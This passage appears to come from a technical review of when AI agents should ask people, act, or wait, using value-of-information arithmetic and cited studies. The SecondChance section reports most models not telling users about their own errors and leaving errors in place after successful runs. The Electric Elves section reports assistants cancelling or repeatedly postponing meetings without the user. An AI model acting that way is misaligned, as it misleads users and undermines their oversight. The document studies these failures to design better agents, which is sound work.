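Take a person who never errs, at the prompt or afterwards. Asking her first is worth *pG* − *c*. Acting first is worth *pG* minus (1 − *p*) times the effective loss. If she is certain to notice a wrong action in time, the effective loss is just *u*, and asking first is better only if

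(1 − *p*)*u* > *c*

At a belief of 0.9 the left side is 0.5, so the agent should act. Over ten deletions, asking first costs 10, while acting first leads on average to one restoration, which costs 5. Asking would be worthwhile only if undoing a mistake cost more than 10, or more than about 20.7 if her answers at the prompt have the usual pass and catch rates.

In the deletion example, a correction only restores the files, but in other tasks the agent also learns from it what to do next. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes this in the criterion by defining the value of acting as the immediate expected reward, plus what the agent can expect to gain by acting again after a correction, minus the burden of the correction on the user. The agent asks only if the value of asking is higher. Much of the earlier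 work on clarifying questions left out the second attempt because it assumed that the conversation ended once the assistant had acted.

Suppose a user asks the agent to archive "the old reports", and two folders fit the description. The agent is 90% sure which one the user means. Archiving the right folder is worth 10, whether on the first or second attempt. Putting back the wrong one subtracts 5, and asking subtracts 1. If the user is certain to object to a mistake, acting first is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 5) = 9.5, while asking an infallible user is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent should act. But if the first attempt is final and a mistake subtracts 60, acting is worth only 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, and the agent should ask. If the agent is only 60% sure, it should ask even when the user is certain to object to a mistake, because acting first is then worth 8.

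The absence of a complaint is also evidence that a deletion was right. If people object to 90% of wrong deletions and never to good ones, a deletion that draws no complaint raises the agent's belief that it was right from 0.9 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or 0.989. A yes at the prompt raises it only to 0.966. If people notice just 20% of wrong deletions, silence raises the belief only to 0.918, so an agent should give silence little weight unless it knows that somebody is looking.

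An agent can use this by acting on a small part first. Divide the files into ten equal batches, and suppose that somebody needs either all of them or none. The agent deletes one batch and waits. If the files are needed, there is a 90% chance that someone objects, the agent restores that batch at a cost of 0.5, and it leaves the others alone. Otherwise it deletes the rest and, at worst, loses the full 60. The expected value is

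9 − 0.1 × (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 60) = 8.36

compared with 7.95 for deleting everything at once and 7.24 for asking first. Even if nothing can be restored, deleting one batch first is worth 7.86, because an objection still saves the other nine. Asking first is then worth 5.75, so the gradual approach is better unless the wait costs more than about 2.1. It does depend on the batches being alike. If each has a different owner, silence about the first says little about the second.

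Corrections have one advantage over answers at a prompt because the person can see what the action did. Many of the mistaken approvals in Hossain and colleagues' experiment came from volunteers who couldn't see what a request would lead to. But someone still has to check the result, and the daily users Pu and colleagues interviewed already felt that watching their agents wasted time. Any extra time people spend checking counts against acting first.

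### How well agents repair their own errors

An agent that noticed and fixed its own mistakes would have a high *r* without any help from people. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested whether current models can do this. The researchers collected errors that ten open-weight models had made in simulated customer service, in sequences of scripted requests and in tasks across personal apps, and selected 129 that had left something to repair. They restored each environment to its state just after the error and had 12 models continue from there, for 5,760 runs in all. Most such errors give no warning. For instance, when an agent turned on roaming for the wrong phone line, the tool reported success.

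Ten of the models faced all 129 errors. The other two, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, faced only the 75 from customer service and scripted requests. Each model tried to recover from each error under four conditions: with no help, with a notice that an earlier action had been a mistake, with the mistaken action pointed out, and with a repair plan. A full recovery meant correcting the error, leaving other protected data intact and finishing the task. In the customer-service tasks, the agent also had to tell the user about the error.

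| Help given | Errors corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Full recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol | Errors corrected, all models | Full recoveries, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Mistake pointed out | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol did best by a wide margin. With its unaided 21% as *r* in the running example, the effective loss is still about 48 and the person's answer is worth 2.9, so the agent should ask. Pointing out the mistake made little difference to most models, which suggests that noticing an error is only part of the difficulty. Deletions were especially hard to repair. Six errors in the personal-app tasks deleted a record, and Dokme and colleagues had shown that each could be fixed. But even when given a repair plan, ten models restored a record in only 2 of 60 runs.

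Some errors could not be repaired even immediately after they were made. The researchers demonstrated a fix for 57 of the 129 errors, proved that 15 had none, and could not settle the other 57. They also checked 30 of the scripted-request runs step by step to find when repair became impossible. They could identify the exact moment in nine runs, and in all nine it was the mistaken action itself. In another 14, the error was still fixable at the end of the run. For errors like those nine, only a pause before the action could help, because closer attention afterwards would come too late.

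A person can't undo an error that nobody mentions. In the customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol told the user about the error in 74% of its runs without a plan, but no other model did so in more than 6%. Errors can also remain after a task succeeds. In the personal-app tasks, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place, and in some of these a duplicate payment remained. An operator who estimates *r* from completed tasks will therefore set it too high.

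These figures probably understate what the best agents can do. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, several of them small, and GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort. The models were also mostly repairing another model's errors. The 129 errors are not a random sample of everyday mistakes, so 21% is at best a rough estimate of *r*.

### Information that arrives by itself

Sometimes the agent can learn what it needs by waiting. Suppose it is deciding whether to delete some files, and the log of tomorrow's quarterly report will show whether the report uses them. If nobody can restore the files once they are deleted, deleting them today is worth 3. If the agent waits for the log, it will delete the files only if they are unused. That is worth 9 before accounting for the delay, so waiting is worth 9β, where β is the share of the value that remains after a day's delay.

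Economists call the benefit of learning in such cases quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The idea goes back to two papers on the environment. *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) argued that uncertainty about environmental costs calls for more caution towards activities whose damage is permanent. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) used the example of plans for a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. It proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are neutral towards risk. The figure of 3 for deleting today is such an average, and it leaves out what the agent would know tomorrow.

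Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the calculation for two periods. An agent that waited but learned nothing could still delete the files tomorrow, for a value of 3β. Traeger calls this the simple option value. Quasi-option value is what learning adds, which is 9β − 3β = 6β. Acting today is right only if it is worth more than the two together:

3 > 3β + 6β

In this case, the agent should wait unless β, the fraction of the value left after a day's delay, is below one third. Waiting is less attractive in Traeger's example, a project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Starting now has an expected value of 1. Waiting to learn the payoff has an expected value of 1.5β, so waiting is better only if β is above two thirds.

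Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, makes the general point that quasi-option value is not quite the same as the value of information. At β = 0.9, the quasi-option value of the deletion is 5.4. But an agent with no prospect of learning anything would delete the files today for 3, so the prospect of seeing the log improves its decision by only 8.1 − 3 = 5.1.

Waiting can also be better than asking. Asking the person today is worth 5.75 after the query cost, and waiting for the log is worth 8.1 at β = 0.9, so the agent should wait. If delay reduces the value of waiting more, and β falls below about 0.64, asking becomes the better choice. Quasi-option value matters much less when an action can probably be undone. If somebody could probably restore the files, with *r* = 0.9 and *u* = 5, deleting them today is worth 7.95, nearly as much as waiting.

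### When better information does not favour waiting

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) proves that for a choice between acting and not acting, the better the information on its way, the stronger the case for keeping one's options open. The value of an irreversible action doesn't depend on how much the agent learns afterwards, because the agent can no longer use what it learns, whereas better information can only raise the value of waiting. An agent that would wait for a rough hint should therefore also wait for a precise answer, provided both take equally long.

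The result can fail when the choice is a matter of degree. Epstein considers a person who divides her wealth between spending now and saving for two later periods. Money she has spent is gone, so saving is the flexible choice. Before she decides how much to put into a risky investment, she may learn something about its return. The chance to learn gives her a reason to save more, because she can invest the money more wisely. It also makes her better off later, which is a reason to spend more now.

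Which effect is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. Better information makes her save more if her risk aversion is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1. Suppose the investment is equally likely to double or halve her money, and that she earns no interest on her first savings and doesn't discount the future. With a risk aversion of 2, she saves 67.9% of her wealth if she will learn nothing, and 67.6% if she will learn the return in advance. With a risk aversion of 0.5, the share rises from 68.0% to 68.6%.

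Epstein's general condition concerns the value of keeping a little more in reserve, as a function of the decision-maker's later beliefs. Better information favours flexibility if that function is convex (curves upwards) and commitment if it is concave. If the function is neither, better information can favour either, depending on its kind. In another of his examples, a planner can turn farmland into roads but not back again. The condition there favours flexibility, so the planner paves less when better information is coming. A later paper, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, argues that the intuitive result holds more widely than economists had generally recognised.

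An agent deciding how many files to delete also faces a choice of degree. If the gains and losses add up from file to file, it can treat each file as a separate yes-or-no decision, and better information will favour waiting. If they don't, for instance because it must free a fixed amount of disk space, the agent has to check Epstein's condition.

### When the pause cannot be undone

So far we have assumed that the agent can always act later, but sometimes pausing closes off an option. In climate policy, for example, emissions can do permanent damage while a government waits, but spending on equipment to cut them may be just as hard to reverse.

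Suppose an agent is about to buy a discounted, non-refundable ticket, with the same gain, loss and belief as in the irreversible deletion. The offer may expire while the agent waits for the person's answer, and an expired offer is worth nothing. Asking is then worth 6.75 times the chance that the offer is still open, minus 1, while buying at once is worth 3. The agent should ask only if the chance of losing the offer is below about 0.41.

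If the agent knows the deadline, it can do better by asking, waiting until just before the offer expires, and buying the ticket if no answer has come. It gets 6.75 if she replies in time and 3 if she doesn't, minus 1 for asking in either case. This is better than buying at once if the chance of no reply is below about 0.73. If the agent would not take the pending action by default, it follows the same plan but lets the offer lapse when no answer comes.

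When a fault is spreading, each minute of waiting adds harm. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a program is corrupting customer records and is about to shut it down. The gain and loss are again 10 and 60, and a real fault does 0.5 of damage for every minute the agent waits, so the expected damage is 0.45 a minute. An immediate answer from her has a net value of 2.75, so asking stops being worthwhile if she takes more than about six minutes.

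A temporary step can give the agent more time in both cases. The agent might suspend the program without closing it, or reserve the ticket without paying for it. If such a step stops the damage or keeps the offer open, and costs less than 2.75 in total, the agent should take it and then ask.

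## Planning more than one question ahead

Most calculations so far have let the agent ask one question and then decide. In practice, it may be able to ask a second person, run a test or wait for a late reply. A myopic calculation leaves out these options, so the agent can ask too little or too much.

### When one answer is worth nothing and two are not

Suppose the agent is 97% sure that the files are unused, and two reviewers are available. Each has a pass rate of 0.8 and a catch rate of 0.7. If one of them says no, the agent's belief falls to 0.902, which is still above the 0.857 it needs, so it deletes the files anyway. A single answer is therefore worth 0, and a myopic agent never asks.

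If both say no, the belief falls to 0.725 and the agent drops the deletion. The chance that the deletion is bad and both reject it is 0.03 × 0.7² = 0.0147, and the chance that it is good and both reject it is 0.97 × 0.2² = 0.0388. The pair of answers is worth

0.0147 × 60 − 0.0388 × 10 = 0.49

The agent needs the second answer only if the first is no, which happens 21.5% of the time, so it asks 1.215 questions on average. The plan is worthwhile if the query cost is below about 0.41. If the agent had to send both questions at once, asking would be worthwhile only at a query cost below 0.25.

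The two answers have to be independent. A robot can often overcome sensor noise by taking another reading, but *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots* (Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey, 2011) points out that asking a person again does not produce a different observation. If the first reviewer repeats her no, the belief stays at 0.902. Asking two people who rely on the same summary is not much better. If the second reviewer merely echoes the first in more than about 42% of cases, the two answers together are worth nothing.

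### When later evidence makes a question unnecessary

In the running example with a query cost of 2, the person's answer is worth 3.75, so a myopic agent asks. But suppose a free automated test will run before the deletion takes effect, and it exposes half of all bad deletions and never flags a good one. With the test alone, the agent can expect 9 − 0.05 × 60 = 6. With the test and the person's answer, it can expect 8.55 − 0.015 × 60 = 7.65. The question adds only 1.65, less than its cost of 2, so the agent should skip it.

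The order of the test and the question also matters. At a query cost of 1, asking before the test adds 0.65. Waiting for the test and asking only if it finds nothing adds 0.70, because one time in twenty the test makes the question unnecessary.

Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, measured this kind of overvaluation in small simulations. In one, an agent made two moves through a branching tree without knowing the probabilities of where each move would lead. It could ask its operator for the true probabilities for one move. The myopic estimate of the gain from the best question was 0.0212, close to the 0.0202 the agent actually gained when it learned nothing else. When the agent then received one more randomly chosen answer for free, its own question added only 0.0164. With two free answers, its question added 0.0121, so the myopic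 estimate was 75% too high. An agent relying on that estimate would sometimes have asked when it should not have.

The calculation was still good at choosing which question to ask. Even with the free answers, its choice did about as well as the best single question picked in hindsight. Its main weakness was judging whether the question was worth asking.

In another of their simulations, the agent had to cross a grid of nine cells and could ask one question. It gained 0.869 if it waited to ask until the answer could affect its next move, compared with 0.715 if it asked at the start. Waiting made no difference when the unknowns were the rewards in the cells.

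### The value of continuing

A non-myopic calculation gives each belief *p* a value *V*(*p*), the highest payoff the agent can expect from that point on. The agent can act, drop the action, or accept a penalty to ask a question and then continue from its new belief.

*V*(*p*) = max { *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*,  0,  −*c* + P(yes) *V*(*p* after yes) + P(no) *V*(*p* after no) }

The equation is recursive because *V* appears on both sides. The myopic calculation assumes that no further question can be asked, so it replaces *V* on the right with the value of acting or of dropping the action, whichever is higher. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which sets out a framework for agents that offer help unprompted, gives both a full recursive version and a one-step approximation.

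If the number of questions is limited, the agent can solve the equation by working backwards. Suppose several independent reviewers are available, each with the running example's pass rate of 0.95 and catch rate of 0.7, and each question costs 1. With no questions left, the agent deletes the files if its belief is above 0.857. With one left, it should ask if its belief is between 0.69 and 0.965, as before. With two left, it uses those results to calculate the value of each possible answer.

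At a belief of 0.6, for example, a yes raises the belief to 0.826. That is inside the band for one remaining question, so the agent asks again, with an expected value of 3.72 before it hears the second answer. A no lowers the belief to 0.10, and the agent drops the deletion. The agent hears a yes to the first question 69% of the time, so asking that question is worth 0.69 × 3.72 − 1 = 1.57. An agent allowed only one question would drop the deletion without asking.

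Repeating the calculation gives these stopping boundaries:

| Questions left | Drop the deletion below | Delete without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0.965 |
| 2 | 0.486 | 0.965 |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.969 |
| 4 | 0.300 | 0.970 |
| No limit | about 0.30 | about 0.97 |

The lower boundary moves a long way because a yes from one of these reviewers is weak evidence, and an agent that can ask more questions can require several yeses. At a belief of 0.5, one answer is worth nothing. With three reviewers, the agent can ask them in turn, stop at the first no, and delete the files only if all three say yes. It then carries out a good deletion 86% of the time and a bad one 2.7% of the time. It asks 2.12 questions on average, and the plan has a net value of 1.36.

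At the usual belief of 0.9, asking one question gives the agent an expected value of 5.75 after the query cost, and an unlimited supply of reviewers raises this only to about 5.96. Planning only one question ahead does the most harm when the agent starts out doubtful or nearly certain.

### Wald's sequential test

When the agent can ask unlimited questions, the boundaries are fixed, and the problem resembles one that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s. In his sequential probability ratio test, the experimenter collects observations until the evidence for one hypothesis over the other leaves a set interval.

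The resemblance is easiest to see on a scale of log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where each answer moves the agent's belief by a fixed amount: a yes adds 1.15 and a no subtracts 2.64. The belief about the deletion starts at 2.20. The agent deletes the files if it rises above about 3.47, drops the deletion if it falls below about −0.85, and asks again in between. One yes raises the belief to 3.35, just short of the upper boundary, and a second takes it past. One no lowers it from 2.20 to −0.44, and after a second no the agent drops the deletion.

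Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies the same mathematics to a small language model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through. After each step, the small model estimates its chance of finishing correctly. A myopic rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, and hands over if the estimate is below

*q* − *γ*/*L* + (steps left) × *κ*/*L*

where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of handing over, *L* is the loss from a wrong answer and *κ* is the cost of one more step. If *q* is 0.9, *γ* is 5, *L* is 50, *κ* is 0.1 and 20 steps remain, the threshold is 0.84.

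This rule makes the small model hand over too readily, because the model could take one more step, see how it goes, and still hand over afterwards. Shaikh compares being able to wait with holding a stock option, which has value even if nobody expects the share price to rise. He proves that the best policy is again a threshold, which changes as the steps run out. But his test with real coding models used a constant threshold, so only his simulations provide evidence about the full recursive solution.

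### Why exact solutions are hard

The deletion is a very small case of a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022) describe the general form in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*. An agent acts in a world whose true state it can't see. Each action brings a reward that depends on the hidden state, may change that state, and gives the agent a noisy clue about it. The agent combines the clues into a belief about the state, and a policy specifies what to do for each belief. In the deletion, the hidden state is whether anyone needs the files, and the person's answer is the clue.

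The standard teaching example has two doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with treasure. Opening the treasure door gains 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Suppose the game ends when a door opens. A myopic agent listens once, then compares opening a door now, worth −6.5 points on average, with listening once more and then opening, worth −7.5. It opens the door and finds the tiger 15% of the time. An agent that looks further ahead listens until the clues for one door outnumber those for the other by three. It listens 4.2 times on average, chooses correctly 99.5% of the time, and has an expected total gain of 5.2 points.

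Planning further ahead is difficult because the number of plans grows so quickly. An agent with one question has six plans for the deletion: delete, drop, or ask and then follow one of four rules for responding to the answer. Each further question squares the number of plans and adds two, so there are 38 plans with up to two questions, 1,446 with up to three and 2,090,918 with up to four. Only eight of those two million plans are best for at least one belief in this example, and an exact algorithm can discard the rest as it goes. But in larger problems too many plans remain, and according to Lauri and colleagues, exact methods suit problems with up to a few dozen hidden states. An agent tidying 20 folders, each of which somebody may or may not need, faces about a million hidden states.

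Approximate methods need less computation. Some calculate good plans only for a selected set of beliefs. Others plan only from the agent's current belief and plan again after each step.

A popular shortcut in planning is to assume that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. This makes the calculation easy, but it is unsuitable for deciding when to ask because it leaves the agent with no reason to give up reward for information. Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, show this with a version of the tiger problem in which finding the treasure earns 100, finding the tiger earns 0, and listening subtracts 1 and is always accurate. An agent that listens first earns 99, while a planner that uses the shortcut opens a door at random and earns 50 on average.

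### Approximations for choosing questions

A less drastic approximation keeps the myopic calculation but checks whether several questions might be worth asking together when none is worth asking alone. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991) developed it for medical diagnosis in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*. If any single test has a positive net value, the program recommends the best one. Otherwise it ranks the tests by net value and calculates the net value of the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these sets has a positive net value, the program recommends the first test, then repeats the calculation once the result is in.

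In the example with two reviewers, this method finds the pair of questions that the myopic rule misses, but only if the query cost is below 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.41, the agent still asks too little because the method counts the full cost of both answers, although the agent would usually stop after the first. The method also doesn't prevent the agent from asking too much, since it accepts any question that looks worthwhile by itself.

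Valuing even one large set of tests is laborious, because *m* yes-or-no results can come out in 2*ᵐ* ways. Heckerman and colleagues avoid listing them all by adding up independent evidence on the log-odds scale. With many tests, the total roughly follows a bell curve, so they need only its average and spread under each hypothesis. An agent with three reviewers can list all eight outcomes instead.

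The value of a set of observations also depends on whether the agent must choose them all in advance. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, distinguish choosing a fixed set from following a conditional plan, in which each result determines what to observe next. They give efficient exact methods for both when the unknowns form a chain, such as hourly temperatures in a room, where each depends directly only on its neighbours. An agent's workflow could have this form if the correctness of each step depended only on the step before.

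Krause and Guestrin prove that, beyond chains, choosing the best observations is extremely hard even for some simple branching networks. Just computing the value of a set of observations is hard in general when one hidden fact has many independent signs, as when an agent has many different reviewers. They also warn that repeatedly choosing whichever observation looks best next carries no general guarantee. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives a guarantee for information gain, but a question can remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the decision.

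Despite the lack of guarantees, myopic choices often do well. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which choosing myopically did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. When Cohn and colleagues let their agent ask two questions, choosing each one myopically beat the best fixed pair in two of four tests and came close in the other two. The agent could choose its second question after hearing the first answer, which partly made up for not planning ahead.

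Results were more mixed for longer sequences of questions. In *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) simulated an agent on a grid of 441 cells that could ask which way its operator would move from any cell. They compared choosing questions by expected gain with asking about the cells where the operator's choice was most uncertain, in four versions of the task that differed in how much future rewards counted. Choosing by expected gain did better on the first question in all four versions, but in one version the uncertainty method had overtaken it by the fourth question. The researchers did not test a fully planned sequence because they considered it intractable to compute.

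### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

When the discounted ticket had a known deadline, the agent could wait until just before it, but without a known deadline it has to decide how long to wait for a reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, faced this problem with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California.

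In the first version, an assistant that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for a reply while other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a time-out, after which the assistant decided for itself. One assistant then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user hadn't replied within five minutes. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

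The researchers replaced this with planned sequences. They write H(5)A for a plan in which the person has control for five minutes and then the agent takes the decision back. The best deadline depends on how quickly the person is likely to reply, how fast the harm from waiting grows and how much better her decision would be.

In the running example, her answer improves the decision by 3.75. If she is at her desk and takes five minutes on average to reply, with the same chance of replying in every minute, each minute of waiting brings an expected gain of 3.75/5 = 0.75. The agent should keep waiting as long as the next minute costs less than that. Suppose people are waiting too, and the cost per minute starts at zero and rises by 0.05 every minute. The agent should then stop waiting after 15 minutes and make the decision itself. If it reaches her on a handheld device and she takes an hour on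 average, the expected gain per minute is 0.0625, and it should stop waiting after just over a minute. Scerri and colleagues used these average reply times for their users.

A fixed five-minute time-out is therefore wrong in both places. At her desk, it gains 2.04 over deciding at once, before subtracting the query cost, while a 15-minute deadline would gain 2.56. On the handheld, it loses 0.29. If the cost per minute stayed constant instead of rising, the agent should either wait for an answer without a deadline or not wait at all, because its prospects after ten minutes of waiting would be the same as at the start.

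An agent can also move the deadline at some inconvenience, for instance by postponing the meeting. Scerri and colleagues find that this is most useful when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. The extra time is wasted if the person probably won't answer, and unnecessary if she is about to. An agent that plans ahead can also see that one 15-minute postponement is better than a long series of short ones, and so avoid the mistake of the assistant that moved its meeting almost 50 times.

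About ten people used Electric Elves between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The researchers report that once the assistants planned in this way, none repeated the earlier serious mistakes. This evidence comes from their own group, without a controlled comparison. Their planner also assumed that users' answers were always correct. Fallible answers are easy to include, because they reduce the gain from waiting. In the desk example, the agent should wait 24 minutes for a person who never errs, compared with 15 for the usual person.

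### Helpers who may be absent or wrong

Rosenthal and colleagues planned for both problems at once. A robot could ask people in the offices it passed where it was, but not which way to go. Each person had an availability (the chance of replying), an accuracy (the chance that a reply was right) and a penalty for asking, which applied only if the person replied.

An agent can use these numbers to choose whom to ask first. Suppose the person in the running example replies 60% of the time, and a less careful colleague, whose answer is worth 3, always replies. With a query cost of 1 for each reply, asking her alone has a net value of 0.6 × 2.75 = 1.65, and asking the colleague alone has a net value of 2. Asking her first, and the colleague only if she doesn't reply, has a net value of 1.65 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.45. This is the best plan unless waiting to see whether she replies lowers its value by more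 than 0.45.

Silence can also be informative. In one of Rosenthal and colleagues' test problems, a robot chooses whether to head for office A or office B. It reaches the office it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise ends up in the other one. The robot can't tell which office it has reached, and the exit that gains 10 in one office loses 10 in the other. The person in A replies 70% of the time and the person in B 40%, always correctly, and each reply reduces the robot's reward by 1. Heading for B has an expected reward of 8.0, compared with 6.4 for A, even though the robot is less likely to get help that way. If it heads for B and nobody answers, the probability that it is in B is 0.86, so it can choose its exit with some confidence. If it heads for A and nobody answers, the probability that it is in A is only 0.6.

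When a robot doesn't know how available people are, a question can be worthwhile partly because it helps the robot find out. In Rosenthal and colleagues' simulations, the robot began by assuming that nobody would ever reply. A robot that always followed its current best plan then had no reason to ask, so it learned very slowly that people were available. Rosenthal and colleagues made their robot sometimes try random actions. Over 5,000 runs, it estimated the two availabilities at 67% and 41%, close to the true 70% and 40%.

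### Multi-step methods for language-model agents

Language models add a further difficulty, because there is no short list of what a user might want or what the agent might ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that existing POMDP solvers can't handle goals and conversations in ordinary language. On every turn, their program has a language model write several guesses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's reply to a question, revises the scores and estimates how good the agent's best action would be.

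Apart from the user's possible correction, the program looks ahead only to one question and the action that follows. It can therefore still miss questions that are worth asking only as a pair, like those to the two reviewers.

Other researchers train the agent to ask well, so that it doesn't have to calculate whether to ask each time. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) treats a conversation as a POMDP in which the model can think, ask or answer. The model works directly from the conversation, without an explicit belief, and learns from rewards given at each turn of conversations with a simulated user. *CaRT* (2025) focuses on teaching a model when to stop gathering information. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) takes a similar approach in robotics, using a neural network to condense the robot's recent history and a map of its surroundings into a substitute for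 the belief.

Training can in principle teach an agent that one question can make a later one useful, so that it needs no lookahead when it runs. But many such methods assume a fixed penalty for each query, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out. An agent trained to interrupt someone who is free may therefore need retraining before it works with someone who is busy.

A simpler way to make an agent consider later questions is to give it a budget of questions. Suppose it has one left today and a 60% chance of later facing the deletion in the running example, where asking has a net value of 2.75. Using the question now gives up 0.6 × 2.75 = 1.65 on average, so the agent should save it unless asking now has a net value above 1.65.

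*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tested agents with budgets of this kind against an adapted value-of-information rule. Under the same budgets, the two made almost the same number of requests, but the agents with the adapted rule earned 4.5 points less reward, and a judge rated the value of their requests 8.8 points lower. Among the questions that passed the rule, its estimates did not correlate with the judge's ratings. The rule measured how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not how much it would improve the agent's action. The result is therefore stronger evidence against asking simply to reduce uncertainty than against the value-of-information criterion.

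## Tests with language-model agents

In the examples so far, the agent already had its probabilities and payoffs. An agent built on a language model has to get them from the model, usually by prompting it several times before each decision. Three research groups have built agents that calculate the value of a question this way. A fourth trained a model to ask informative questions, and a fifth measured whether ordinary agents ask about the facts that matter.

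### How a language model fills in the formula

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", as in the case from Anthropic's log. The language model first lists what the user might mean, such as deleting only the copies on their own machine or deleting the branches on the shared server too. It gives each meaning θ a probability *b*(θ), and it gives each action *a* a score *U*(θ, *a*) for how well it would suit that meaning. It also writes a few possible questions, predicts how the user would answer each one under each meaning, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer *y*. The rest is arithmetic:

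value of acting now: *V*(*b*) = maxₐ Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

net value of a question = Σ P(*y*) *V*(*b* after *y*) − *V*(*b*) − *c*

Each of these steps can go wrong, starting with the list. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have the model write five guesses at the user's meaning. If the true meaning is not among them, no simulated answer will be based on it, and a question that would uncover it can look worthless. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication* by giving the model a complete list, such as 15 possible diseases.

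The probabilities are the next weak point. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program has the model score each guess from 0 to 10, then divides each score by the total. If one guess scores 10 and four others score 1 each, the first gets a probability of 10/14, or 0.71. That would be too low to justify the deletion in the running example, even if the other four guesses are far-fetched.

The model tends to predict typical answers. Dong and colleagues' medical prompt has it predict what a patient with each disease would normally say, so unusual symptoms steer the agent away from the right diagnosis. The model also guesses the action scores. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program, it scores its own draft answers without knowing the correct one.

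A less obvious problem is that re-estimating the probabilities can make a useless question seem valuable. Dong and colleagues add the imagined question and answer to the conversation and ask the model for new probabilities instead of applying Bayes' rule, so the new probabilities need not average out to the old ones. Suppose the model becomes slightly more confident whenever the conversation gets longer, so that its belief about the deletion rises from 0.90 to 0.92 whatever the person says. The value of deleting then rises from 3 to 4.4. The agent would value the question at 1.4 and ask it at a query cost of 1, although it would learn nothing from the answer.

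### Twenty questions, diagnoses, flights and shopping

Dong and colleagues tested the rule in four domains, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both well behind current models. In a game of twenty questions, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In a medical task, it had to diagnose a patient for a reward of 10. It also predicted which of three flights a traveller would prefer, given five earlier choices, and shopped online, following requests that the researchers had made vague by removing details.

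The researchers compared the rule with agents that never asked, asked a fixed number of questions, asked when they judged it necessary, or kept asking until their stated confidence reached a threshold. The fixed numbers and thresholds had to be tuned for each task and cost per question, while the rule needed no tuning. By the researchers' count, the rule matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Their tables show it falling short in five, so they presumably counted the three smallest shortfalls, of 0.26 points or less, as ties.

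One pair of games shows how the rule takes the stakes into account. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both. In the animal game, the agent using the rule stopped after eight questions with the right animal and a stated confidence of 55%, while an agent with a 90% confidence threshold continued to the seventeenth question. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped at the ninth question with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The agent using the rule still estimated the value of another question at 0.70, and it reached the correct diagnosis, constipation, after 13 questions.

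The researchers also varied the cost per question for Gemini. The scores below combine ten animal games with one diagnosis. The best alternative is whichever one scored highest at each cost.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Its score | Score of the value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 90% confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
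| 0.05 | five questions every time | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 50% confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The rule's lead of 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05 may be partly luck. In another table for the same model, games and cost, the rule leads the best alternative by only 0.26 points (4.05 to 3.79).

### Why the rule lost when questions were expensive

Tuning can explain some of the loss at a cost of 0.10, where the winning threshold was the best of several, but not the loss at 0.20, where the winner never asked. An agent with accurate estimates asks only when it expects to gain more than the question costs, so on average it should do at least as well as one that never asks. Since this agent did worse, its estimates of the gain from asking must have been too high.

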